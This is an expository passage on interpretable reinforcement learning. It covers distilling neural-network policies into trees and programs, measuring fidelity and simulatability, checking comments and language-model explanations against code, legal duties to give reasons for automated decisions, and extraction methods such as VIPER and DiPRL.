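Comparing how easy functions are to follow requires a measure of simulatability. Researchers can give people a function and some inputs and see how often they predict the output, but such studies are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two proxies that need no human subjects. It uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out one choice by hand, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it.

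These can conflict, as the coded buyer shows. The weighted formula and the 121-entry table make the same choice on every possible offer. A decision tree that tests one value at a time can match them, but it needs at least 16 leaves, or end points, because it has to approximate a slanted boundary with steps.

| Form | Work for one choice | Whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | Two multiplications, an addition and a comparison | One line |
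| Decision tree | At most five comparisons | 16 leaves |
| Table | Finding one entry | 121 entries |

The table might suit a clerk who processes one offer at a time, but an auditor who has to approve the whole policy would surely prefer the formula.

Kohler and colleagues measured about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks, which they had fitted to imitate larger networks in games and control tasks. They first "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even when one had many more parameters than another.

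After unfolding, trees did better than neural networks on time. This agrees with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. On size, a neural network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a program follows only one path through the tree for each choice, while someone reading the whole tree has to read every branch.

The best type also depended on the task. In LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, a small neural network gave the best trade-off between reward and readability on both measures. In the video game Pong, a tree did. This variation is to be expected because a tree can express a few sharp thresholds compactly but is clumsy for weighted sums.

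Both measures are based on a program's running time or size on a computer, so they miss much of what makes code readable to people. Replacing "delivery value" with "x7" would make a program slightly smaller but much harder to understand. Unfolding also works poorly for programs with loops, as Kohler and colleagues acknowledge, because the unfolded program may have a different length at each step. The rock-paper-scissors program would be similarly awkward to measure because its tables of counts grow during the match.

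### Pruning a function to make it readable

If a function is too large to follow, people can try to prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune trees that they fitted to neural networks and then ran in the networks' place. The simplest cut merges two neighbouring leaves that lead to the same action, which changes no choices. Their own method goes further and removes the branches the policy uses least. After each cut, it runs the tree again and keeps the cut only if the average reward stays above a floor. It also records every accepted cut, so a reader can see how the large tree became the small one.

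Smaller trees sometimes performed better than larger ones. In a version of LunarLander, the average reward was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Results varied so much between episodes that some of the drop at 116 leaves may be noise, but someone who had stopped there would have had a tree that was harder to read and apparently worse than the one with 32.

Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of leaves. They accept that this is only a proxy, and they had no readers test the trees. A larger tree may be easier to understand than a smaller one if its questions are about familiar things.

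Pruning usually changes the policy as well as its description. If the company cut its 16-leaf tree down to the single question "is the price value at least 0.5?", the result would be the price-only rule, which decides 20 of the 121 possible offers differently. The new tree would still describe the policy exactly, because it would now be the policy, but any tests the company had run on the old tree would no longer apply.

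Cutting the least-used branches can also remove a safeguard that is rarely needed. Suppose the coded buyer had a branch that refused very cheap parts because they are usually fakes, and it applied about once a year. A method that counts visits would try to remove this branch early. Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each cut because rarely used branches can matter, but this check would not show a loss if the test period contained no fakes. A sensible precaution is to list the rare cases that matter and include them in every test.

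### Comments and summaries are accounts

Programs written by language models usually include many comments beside individual lines and docstrings, which are descriptions at the top of a function or a larger block of code. The computer ignores this text when choosing an action, so replacing every comment in the rock-paper-scissors program with unrelated text would not change how it plays. Comments and docstrings are therefore accounts of the function, and they can be wrong even though the function is its own policy.

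In the study by Hennes and colleagues, the docstring of the poker program with the highest average result describes a strategy based on "a single, continuous 'bravery' parameter" that adapts to how passive or aggressive the opponent is. The program has no such parameter. The word "bravery" appears only in two docstrings, and the routine that is supposed to adapt it only records which seat the player has. The program estimates the expected winnings from each legal action and picks the highest. The docstring may be left over from an earlier version, since the model revised programs through small search-and-replace edits.

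Summaries by people need checking too. Hennes and colleagues describe the expected-value calculation correctly, but they also write that against an opponent who always calls, the program "only raises with very strong hands." We can check this with a little algebra. Let e be the program's estimate of its chance of winning, and R the size of the raise. If the opponent is certain to call, raising instead of calling adds 2R to the pot and costs the program R, so it changes the expected winnings by

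2Re − R = R(2e − 1)

This is positive whenever e is above 0.5. So the program raises with any hand it estimates is more likely to win than lose, including many that no poker player would call very strong.

A comment can also be too vague to reveal a mistake. The poker deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings, and according to a comment, the program starts with "uniform weights" for the opponent's hand. The weights are uniform over the three ranks, not over the remaining cards. If the program holds a King, only one of the other five cards is a King, so the opponent has it with probability 1/5, but the program starts from 1/3.

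In the rock-paper-scissors program, the docstring singles out one predictor, "meta_imitation", as the most critical. This predictor tries to guess how the opponent is predicting the program, by assuming that the opponent uses whichever method is currently working best for the program itself. Hennes and colleagues describe it in much the same way and call it the program's most advanced component. The code differs from this account in three respects:

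- It compares only five of the program's 32 predictors, so it ignores the others even when one of them is doing best.
- If the best of the five is the one called "reactive", meta_imitation casts no vote. The relevant table stores its counts under entries such as "ROCK", but the code looks for a one-item list containing "ROCK" and finds nothing. The program carries on without an error message.
- Its votes follow the same formula as everyone else's, so nothing in the code makes it more critical than the other 31.

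The program still played very well. Good results are no evidence that the comments are right, or even that every part of the code does what its author intended.

A comment can accurately list the factors a function uses and still give the wrong impression of how much each one matters. In the StarCraft program by Zhang and colleagues, Zealots rank enemy Stalkers by "health fraction, shield fraction, and distance," according to a comment. The formula does add up all three, and a Zealot targets the enemy with the lowest total. But distance matters far more than health, which the comment lists first. Health adds at most 0.2 to the total and shields at most 0.1, while each map unit of distance adds about 0.22. A Zealot will therefore choose a fully healthy enemy over a nearly dead one that is a unit and a half farther away.

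The quickest way to check such an account against the code is to search the code for whatever the account mentions, which is enough to show that "bravery" isn't there. If a component does exist, a tester can log its output. Logging the votes would show how often meta_imitation abstains, and switching it off would show how many throws change. Numbers are worth trying on an example or two, as with the Zealots. Asking another language model to explain the code may help find problems, but its explanation is another account and needs the same checks.

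The best way to check a statement about behaviour is to turn it into a prediction and count how often the prediction holds. Zhang and colleagues tested a program this way on a maze task in which a moving point earns reward for staying inside a goal region. A point that moves too fast will leave the region again, so a good program should brake when the point overshoots the centre. They ran the program on recorded states in which the point was inside the region but moving away from the centre. The program pushed against the direction of movement in 99.87% of these states, while the recorded actions did so in 28.64%.

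These checks can't verify some statements. The poker docstring also describes the strategy as "designed to be difficult for learning opponents to model". A tester could find out whether learning opponents have trouble modeling it, but couldn't tell from the code alone whether it was written this way for that reason.

Comments in one program can also affect programs written later. In the method by Hennes and colleagues, the prompt for each new program contains either its opponents' source code, including comments, or a summary written by a language model. If a docstring about "bravery" went into the next prompt, the model might write a program to beat a strategy that no opponent was playing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt at each program and saw all the opponents, the combined score in rock-paper-scissors was 63.5 with summaries and −54.3 with source code, but the source-code score varied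 enormously between runs. With up to ten rewrites, source code did slightly better, at 84.5 against 67.7. These scores measure how useful the summaries were to the model, not their accuracy.

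## Measuring how well a function describes a network that still decides

The analyst's formula only describes the network buyer, so it can be wrong about what the network will buy. Before anyone relies on it, the analyst should find out how often it is wrong and on which offers.

### Counting agreements

The analyst has to start by choosing the distribution of offers to test, because the result will apply only to offers of that kind. A random sample of last year's offers suits someone forecasting next month's purchases. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats new suppliers needs a sample with plenty of offers from them, even if they sent only 2% of last year's offers.

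The analyst then records the network's choice on every offer in the sample and splits the offers at random into two parts, one for fitting the weights and the threshold and the other for scoring the formula. The analyst shouldn't use the second part until the fitting is finished. Agreement on the offers used for fitting is weak evidence, because a lookup table of those offers would reproduce all of the network's choices on them and be useless for a new offer.

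If f is the network, g is the formula and x₁ to xₙ are the held-out offers, then

fidelity = (1/n) × (1[g(x₁) = f(x₁)] + … + 1[g(xₙ) = f(xₙ)])

where each term counts as 1 if the two choices are the same and 0 if they differ. With 970 agreements on 1,000 held-out offers, the fidelity is 0.97, give or take about one percentage point for the luck of the draw.

This figure should be compared with a baseline. If the network accepts 90% of offers, a rule that accepts every offer already has a fidelity of 0.90. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report an extreme case in *ReShap*, where they fitted decision trees and other readable functions to networks that play video games. One Ms. Pac-Man network chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so the tree fitted to it had a single leaf and agreed with it every time. They rightly treat that result as uninformative.

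The last step is to read through the disagreements. If the formula accepts and the network refuses in 27 out of 30, the formula's threshold is probably too low. If the disagreements go both ways but mostly involve new suppliers, the network is probably responding to something that the formula leaves out. The analyst can then revise the formula, but has to score the new version on fresh offers, since the old held-out offers influenced the revision.

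### Two worked examples

Suppose a network steers a delivery robot along a route of 50 steps, and a decision tree agrees with the network on 95% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that the tree matches the network along the whole route is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. To have a 95% chance of matching a whole route, the tree would have to agree on about 99.9% of steps.

Errors are often not independent, and then the same fidelity per step can give very different numbers of matching routes. If the tree is wrong at every step on the 5% of routes that include a ramp, and right everywhere else, it matches 95% of routes completely. If it makes two or three mistakes on every route, it matches none. Fidelity per step is about 95% in both cases, so it is better to count the matching routes than to calculate their number from fidelity per step.

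In the other example, the network buyer receives 1,000 offers. The choice is easy for 950 of them, and the other 50 are close to the network's decision boundary.

| Offers | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Close to the boundary | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

On close choices, the formula does worse than a coin toss, although with only 50 such offers the true figure could be from about 27% to 54%. The 97% figure is almost irrelevant to the suppliers most likely to dispute a refusal, those whose offers were nearly good enough.

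The analyst should use the network to identify the close cases. If the network outputs a probability of acceptance, the analyst could reasonably count offers between 40% and 60% as close. If it outputs only "accept" or "refuse", the analyst can change the price by €5 and see whether the decision flips. An analyst who used the formula's sums instead would miss any offer that is close for the network but far from the formula's boundary.

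### A decision tree for a power grid

Operators of a power grid can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines, generators and consumers connect at a substation. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trains a network to do this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 219 possible actions, then fits a decision tree with 100 leaves to the network's choices. On test states, the tree picks the network's first choice 78.3% of the time and one of the network's top three choices 99.9% of the time.

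A much simpler rule would also score well on the second measure, where the function is nearly perfect. Dmitruka and Freivalds report that a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the same action for all of them, a switch at substation 8. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same proportions, the other leaves contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of agreement. A rule that always chose that switch would therefore match the network's first choice at least 67.9% of the time, and one of its top three choices at least 89.5% of the time.

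The researchers collected cases for the tree only when at least one line was carrying more than 85% of its limit. This was reasonable, since those are the moments when switching matters, but the result is little evidence of how well the tree describes the network when no line is that heavily loaded.

It is also unclear what should count as the network's choice. During training, the network sampled its actions from a probability distribution that by the end was about as unpredictable as an even choice among four actions. If the network also samples its actions after training, as Dmitruka and Freivalds imply when they discuss its results, even a tree that always picked the network's most probable action would often differ from what the network does.

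This randomness may also have affected the fitting. For each state, the researchers recorded three actions drawn from the network's distribution, so the same state could appear with different labels. They suspect this is why a random forest of 100 trees, which can represent more complicated policies, matched the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time.

When the researchers let the tree run the grid, it lasted longer than the network had. That is promising for anyone who wants to replace the network, but also a sign that the tree behaves differently from the network it describes.

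### SILVER and its human study

SILVER is a method for turning a network's policy into a readable function. Its original version handled simple tasks with two actions. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Their version has four steps:

1. A neural network reduces the screen image to 16 numbers, called features.
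2. For each recorded state, the method estimates how much each feature contributed to the game-playing network's choice. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature to every possible combination of the others.
3. It sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions, according to these contributions, and finds a state roughly midway between each pair of groups.
4. It records the network's action in each of these boundary states and fits a tree or formula to them.

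Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, so the method fits its functions to just 36 states.

The fidelity scores varied widely. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which picks the action with the highest weighted sum, agreed with one network 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with another network only 54.7% of the time but played better than the network did.

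*ReShap*, a follow-up by the same lead author, fits functions to every recorded state instead of a few boundary states. The mismatch between fidelity and performance remained. In a spacecraft-landing game, a tree agreed with one network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's reward, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense for choosing a replacement, but fidelity should come first when choosing a description, because a function that earns nearly twice the network's reward cannot be an accurate account of how the network plays.

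A linear formula can also have high fidelity to a network and still lose the accuracy that made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers, and measured fidelity as the share of the variation in a network's predictions that a linear formula could reproduce. Some formulas reproduced most of that variation but lost the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real data less accurately than a linear formula fitted directly to that data.

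The 2025 SILVER study also tested its Ms. Pac-Man tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each person saw the tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, whatever the network would have done. This measured the tree's simulatability, although the abstract claims an improvement in "human understanding of agent behavior".

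*ReShap* prints a question that can be answered from the 2025 tree alone. Feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. The tree checks whether these are at most 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608 respectively. They are, so the answer is action 7. Someone who had never seen the game could get this right, even though the network might have chosen another action. To test whether the tree helps people understand the network, the researchers could have asked people who had seen the tree to predict the network's action, then compared their answers with those of people who had not seen it.

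*ReShap* reports a study in which 50 people again had to predict the tree's output. It presents the questions as based on its new tree, but they give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the new tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. These values fit the 2025 tree, so the participants' answers are probably about that older tree.

*ReShap* also prints only the top three levels of its trees to keep them legible, but its fidelity scores were measured on the full trees. Anyone given a tree with a fidelity score should ask whether the score was measured on that version.

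### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not call surrogates explanations. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in a tenth of cases, and the people who rely on it cannot tell which. She prefers the terms "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

Rudin's more important point is that a surrogate can agree with a model almost perfectly and still "use completely different features". Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and uses age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and a judge who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the model predicts an arrest because the person is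 black.

Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. The race term in the linear model might be compensating for a nonlinear effect of age, for example, and then it would not be evidence of whether COMPAS uses race.

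The power-grid tree appears to be a real case of a surrogate that relies on different variables from the network it describes. Dmitruka and Freivalds estimated the importance of each input by shuffling its values and measuring the effect. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on how the substations were connected. An operator who used the tree to understand the network would be wrong about which inputs mattered most. The evidence isn't conclusive, because shuffling can give misleading results when inputs are correlated, as they probably are in a power grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that operators think about switching in terms of connections, so the tree may be easier to audit. That is a reason to use the tree as the controller, but it doesn't make the tree a better description of the network.

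Even perfect fidelity would not rule out this kind of error. Suppose the network buyer receives the supplier's distance from the warehouse but not the delivery time, and in last year's order book, delivery time rose exactly in step with distance. The analyst's formula, which puts a value on delivery time, could then match the network on every offer, including the held-out ones. The analyst would discover the mistake only when a supplier 2,000 km away offered to send parts overnight by air, and the network refused an offer that the formula accepts.

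More offers from the same order book would not help, because delivery time and distance are correlated in all of them. The analyst has to construct offers that change the delivery time but keep the distance fixed, and see whether the network's choice changes. Even if the function and the network agreed on every possible offer, the network could still reach its choices by a different calculation, as the 121-entry table does.

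Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, make the same distinction, calling the two kinds "external" and "internal" fidelity. To measure internal fidelity, they used small networks that software can break down into exact linear formulas, one for each region of the input space, so they knew how much each input contributed. They compared these contributions with estimates from SHAP, which SILVER uses for its Shapley values. For a network with 634 regions, SHAP put fewer than one of the five most important inputs in the right position on average.

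### Are approximate accounts still useful?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues, against Rudin and other critics, that an account can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and we rely on those explanations anyway. The paper cites one experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

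The second experiment is better evidence that people understood the model. The radiologists' improvement matters for patients, but highlights can improve people's performance even when they are unrelated to how a system decided, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example illustrates.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares surrogates to the idealized models that scientists use, which are useful despite being literally false, provided users know where they depart from the truth. A fidelity score alone doesn't show this, which is another reason to publish with it the cases where the surrogate and the network disagree.

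Debugging is probably the best use for a surrogate, because an engineer can check anything the surrogate suggests against the network itself. Suppose a tree fitted to the network buyer has a branch that refuses offers whose reference number starts with 9. The engineer can change the first digit on a few refused offers and run the network again. If the decisions change, the engineer has found a fault. If they don't, the tree was wrong, and the check took only a few minutes.

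A sensible-looking surrogate does not show that the network it describes is sound. Hatherley and colleagues accept that surrogate explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a coincidental pattern in its data. Rudin writes that an engineer with a surrogate has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

Rudin's objection is also much harder to answer when the reader can't run the network. A judge who reads that a defendant is high risk because of three previous arrests can't change the number of arrests and see the new score. Rudin proposes doing without the opaque model where possible. She describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

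### When a language model summarizes the surrogate

Most people would rather read a paragraph than a decision tree, so some researchers have a language model put the tree's decisions into prose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision tree to imitate an agent, meaning whatever system is choosing the actions. For each decision, the language model receives the path through the tree and turns it into an explanation. The language model has no access to the agent's policy, so its explanation is an account of the tree, which is itself an account of the agent.

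Errors can enter at both stages. If the tree matches the agent in 90% of cases, the text describes the tree correctly in 90% of cases, and the errors are independent, both are right in only 81% of cases. Even when both are right, the tree may have reached the agent's choice in a different way.

An explanation's wording can completely hide the fitted function between it and the network. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain a Ms. Pac-Man network's choices using a decision tree fitted to the network. One explanation begins, "The agent executed Action 7 because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold". The root threshold is part of the tree, not the network. According to the explanation, the agent also recognized the state as a high-certainty scenario. This claim is based on the network having chosen action 7 in 75,899 of the 76,141 recorded states in that leaf, but that count doesn't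 show how certain the network was in any of them.

A second explanation, for another state, comes from a linear formula fitted to the same network. It says that the agent chose action 7 because a weighted sum came to 6.76, which rounds to 7. The action numbers are only labels, so it would be very odd for a network to choose between them by rounding. Both explanations refer to "the agent", so a reader could not tell that they describe two different surrogates. It would be more accurate to write "a tree fitted to the agent" and give the tree's fidelity.

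Such summaries can still be informative. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested theirs on agents with hand-written policies, so they knew the real reason for each action. For a search-and-rescue agent that explores before it clears any rubble, they checked 20 explanations of actions that served a long-term goal. The explanations identified the agent's strategy in 90% of cases, but its specific goal in only 25%. A tree may imitate hand-written rules more easily than a neural network's policy, however. In a separate study, people who read the explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. This is a more relevant test than SILVER's, because participants had to predict the agent rather than the tree. The researchers also found that people without expertise struggled to spot facts a language model had made up.

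### Legal duties to give reasons

The supplier of parts probably has no legal right to an explanation from the network buyer, but many credit applicants have a right to one from the lender. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the main reasons when they refuse an application. According to the official commentary of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

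The duty to give reasons still applies, even though the agency rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law center NCLC, lists three major changes that took effect on July 21, none of them to this duty. The new rule ends liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm protected groups, weakens the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, from the law firm Husch Blackwell, also lists three major changes and names the same areas in its title.

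A surrogate alone does not seem to satisfy this duty. Suppose a lender's network scores account balances, and a surrogate reproduces its decisions from length of employment. A letter that gave "short employment" as the reason would be false, even if the surrogate's fidelity were 99%, because the network never used that factor. Restricting the surrogate to the network's inputs would help, but the surrogate could still rely on an input that the network ignores.

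The lender could use the surrogate to suggest reasons and then test them on the network. If the surrogate gives the applicant's low balance as a reason, the lender can raise the balance, leave everything else the same, and see whether the network's score improves. It can then compare this effect with the effects of other factors to find the main reasons. The surrogate's weights need not be right, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the score.

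European law requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, after a phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the right includes a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the current text.

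A short surrogate would be easier to understand than the network's millions of weights, but it would describe a procedure the company didn't apply. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result, and a surrogate can help with that. It might indicate, for example, that the customer would have passed with €300 more in monthly income. The company can then run the network with the higher income, and if the customer passes, the statement is true of the network even if the surrogate is unfaithful. Without that check, the statement would depend on the surrogate's accuracy near the boundary, where the formula in the worked example was right only 40% of the time.

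## Putting an extracted function in the network's place

Suppose the company switches off its network and uses the analyst's formula to make its parts-buying decisions, so that the formula becomes the policy. The formula disagreed with the network on 30 of the 1,000 held-out offers. These disagreements were errors when the formula was only a description of the network, but they are now differences between the old policy and the new one, and some may be improvements.

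Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, even though some cost the company more than others. If 29 of the 30 disagreements are over offers where the choice hardly mattered, and the other lets in a batch of counterfeit parts that stops the assembly line, the formula is a poor replacement for the network despite its 97% fidelity. The company therefore needs to know how good the formula's purchasing decisions are, and whether it could make a mistake the company can't afford.

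### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted policies that software could prove safe. Proving anything about a large network was then very slow or impossible, so they extracted a decision tree from the network and proved things about the tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. Run the network, and record its action in each state it reaches.
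2. Draw a sample from the record, favoring states in which a wrong action would cost a lot.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, and add to the record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

Step 4 comes from an older method called DAgger. A tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches states that the network never visited, so a record of the network's runs doesn't show what to do there.

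The weighting in step 2 was new. If V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual, the weight of a state is

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action

Suppose a cart has to balance a pole, and the network predicts 150 more points from either of two states. In the first, the pole is upright, and the worst action would reduce the predicted total to 149. In the second, the pole is about to fall, and the worst action would reduce it to 5. The weights are the sizes of these reductions, 1 and 145, so the second state appears far more often in the tree's training sample.

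Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that counting how often an extracted function disagrees with the network is not enough to judge it as a replacement. In one version, a player starts in the middle and passes through 100 positions on the way to either end. A trapdoor just before the left end leads to 300 points, and the right end is worth slightly less. The network walks left and takes the trapdoor. A function that always walks left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 positions it visits, but it misses the trapdoor and scores nothing. A function that always walks right scores more than 299, even though it agrees with the network in only one position.

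On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER's advantage may depend on the kind of tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of the same size played Pong about equally well with and without VIPER's weighting. They limited the number of leaves rather than the depth, and they let a single test compare two variables, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle.

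The weights also require estimates of future reward, which many networks don't provide. For those networks, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers an action, which may not match how much future reward a mistake would lose.

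### Searching for a program with a network as guide

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) extracted programs instead of trees and explicitly described replacing the network with readable source code. They tested their method mainly in a car-racing simulator.

It is hard to find a good driving program by trial and error, because changing one condition can send the car into a wall. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search, first trains a network to drive and then looks for a program that imitates it. A person supplies a "sketch", a grammar that limits what the program can look like. For the car, the sketch allowed conditions on sensor readings, with a PID controller in each branch. This standard engineering formula adds up three weighted terms: the current error, the recent accumulated error and the latest change in the error.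 The search then goes as follows:

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List short programs that fit the sketch, tune their numbers to imitate the network, and start with the one that earns the most reward on the track.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and add to the record what the network would have done at each moment.
4. Tune programs with a similar structure, and choose the one closest to the network over the whole record.
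5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is almost exactly on the center line, and to 0.40 otherwise.

On the easier of two tracks, the program took 62 seconds per lap and the network took 54. On the harder track, the program took 159 seconds and the network took 110. A search without the network found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track, but after twelve hours it had found none that could finish the harder one. A search without step 3 found no program that could complete a lap of either track.

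The program was slower than the network, but it steered more smoothly and finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. Verma and colleagues attributed much of this to the sketch. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program did better simply because it drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Only 4 of 15 learned to complete the harder track, but all four finished both unfamiliar test tracks, and they lapped the harder track in 2:24, faster than the program. A cautious network could therefore also handle unfamiliar tracks, which had looked like a special strength of programs. Anyone who finds that an extracted function outperforms its network should check for a simple difference like this before crediting the function's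 form.

### Later extraction methods

Much of the later work deals with networks that a small tree or program cannot imitate well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted from such networks perform poorly and argues for learning a tree directly. PROPEL, a 2019 successor to Neurally Directed Program Search, keeps the network but trains it to stay close to what a program can express. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't give the best trade-off between size and performance.

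Richer rules can also help. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula in each. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two formulas were enough to match the network's performance. The push is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. Across nine tasks, though, closer imitation of the network did not always bring higher reward, which the SILVER studies also found. *ORCAID* mentions running such rules in place of the network only as a possibility.

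In *Program Distillation* (2026), the guide is instead a language model, which revises programs over many rounds. The finished programs run without it. Over 27 control tasks, they scored higher on average than networks trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method.

### Cutting a soft program down to a discrete one

Searching for programs is slow partly because a condition is either in the program or not, so the search can't improve the program gradually. Some methods therefore train a soft program, which blends many possible programs by giving each path through the possible structures a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The conditions are gradual too. If a condition tests whether a value is above zero and the value is 0.1, the soft program gives the "if" branch a share of 52.5% and the "else" branch 47.5%. Training can then adjust the weights and conditions in small steps,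 as it does in a network.

A soft program is hard to read, so the last step is to cut it down. The method keeps the structure with the most weight, deletes the rest and makes every condition all-or-nothing. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, analyze what the deletion costs. Let m be the total weight of the deleted paths, Q_del(s) their average value in state s, and Q_keep(s) the average value of the paths that inherit their weight. Then

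change in return = 1/(1 − γ) × average of m × (Q_keep(s) − Q_del(s))

The return is the total reward, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over the states that the cut program visits. If m is 0.25, γ is 0.9 and the deleted paths are worth 0.4 more than the retained ones in every state, the return falls by 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1. If they are worth 0.4 less, it rises by 1. The cut therefore lowers the return when the deleted paths were worth more than the paths that receive their weight, and the loss grows with the amount of weight deleted.

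Hu and colleagues measured the loss for an existing method, π-PRL, and compared it with their own. These are some of their average rewards over three training runs:

| Task | π-PRL, soft program | π-PRL, after the cut | π-PRL, after more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key and open a door) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle (run and jump) | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
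| Ant CrossMaze (walk through a maze) | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

More training repaired the damage in DoorKey but not in the other two tasks, where the cut had removed branches that the program needed. Results for HalfCheetah Hurdle varied greatly between runs, so the exact size of the loss there is uncertain.

DiPRL avoids a sudden cut by penalizing spread-out weights during training. It measures the spread by the entropy H, which is zero when one path has all the weight. Hu and colleagues show that m, the share of weight the cut deletes, is at most H, so if training brings H down to 0.01, the cut can delete at most 1% of the weight. A penalty that is too strong too early makes the program settle on a poor structure, so DiPRL adjusts the strength during training.

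The formula covers only the effect of deleting paths while conditions stay gradual, but the programs in the table also switched to hard thresholds. With a condition value of 0.1, that switch raises the share of the "if" branch from 52.5% to 100%, and changes like this may account for some of the losses. It is safest to measure the return of the final program, because the soft program is a different policy, even if it scores well.

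### Decision trees for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used extraction to argue that the original networks were safe, but left those networks in place. In their simulation, five drones, each controlled by a neural network, move around a 20-by-20 grid, send one another coded messages and try to reach three targets.

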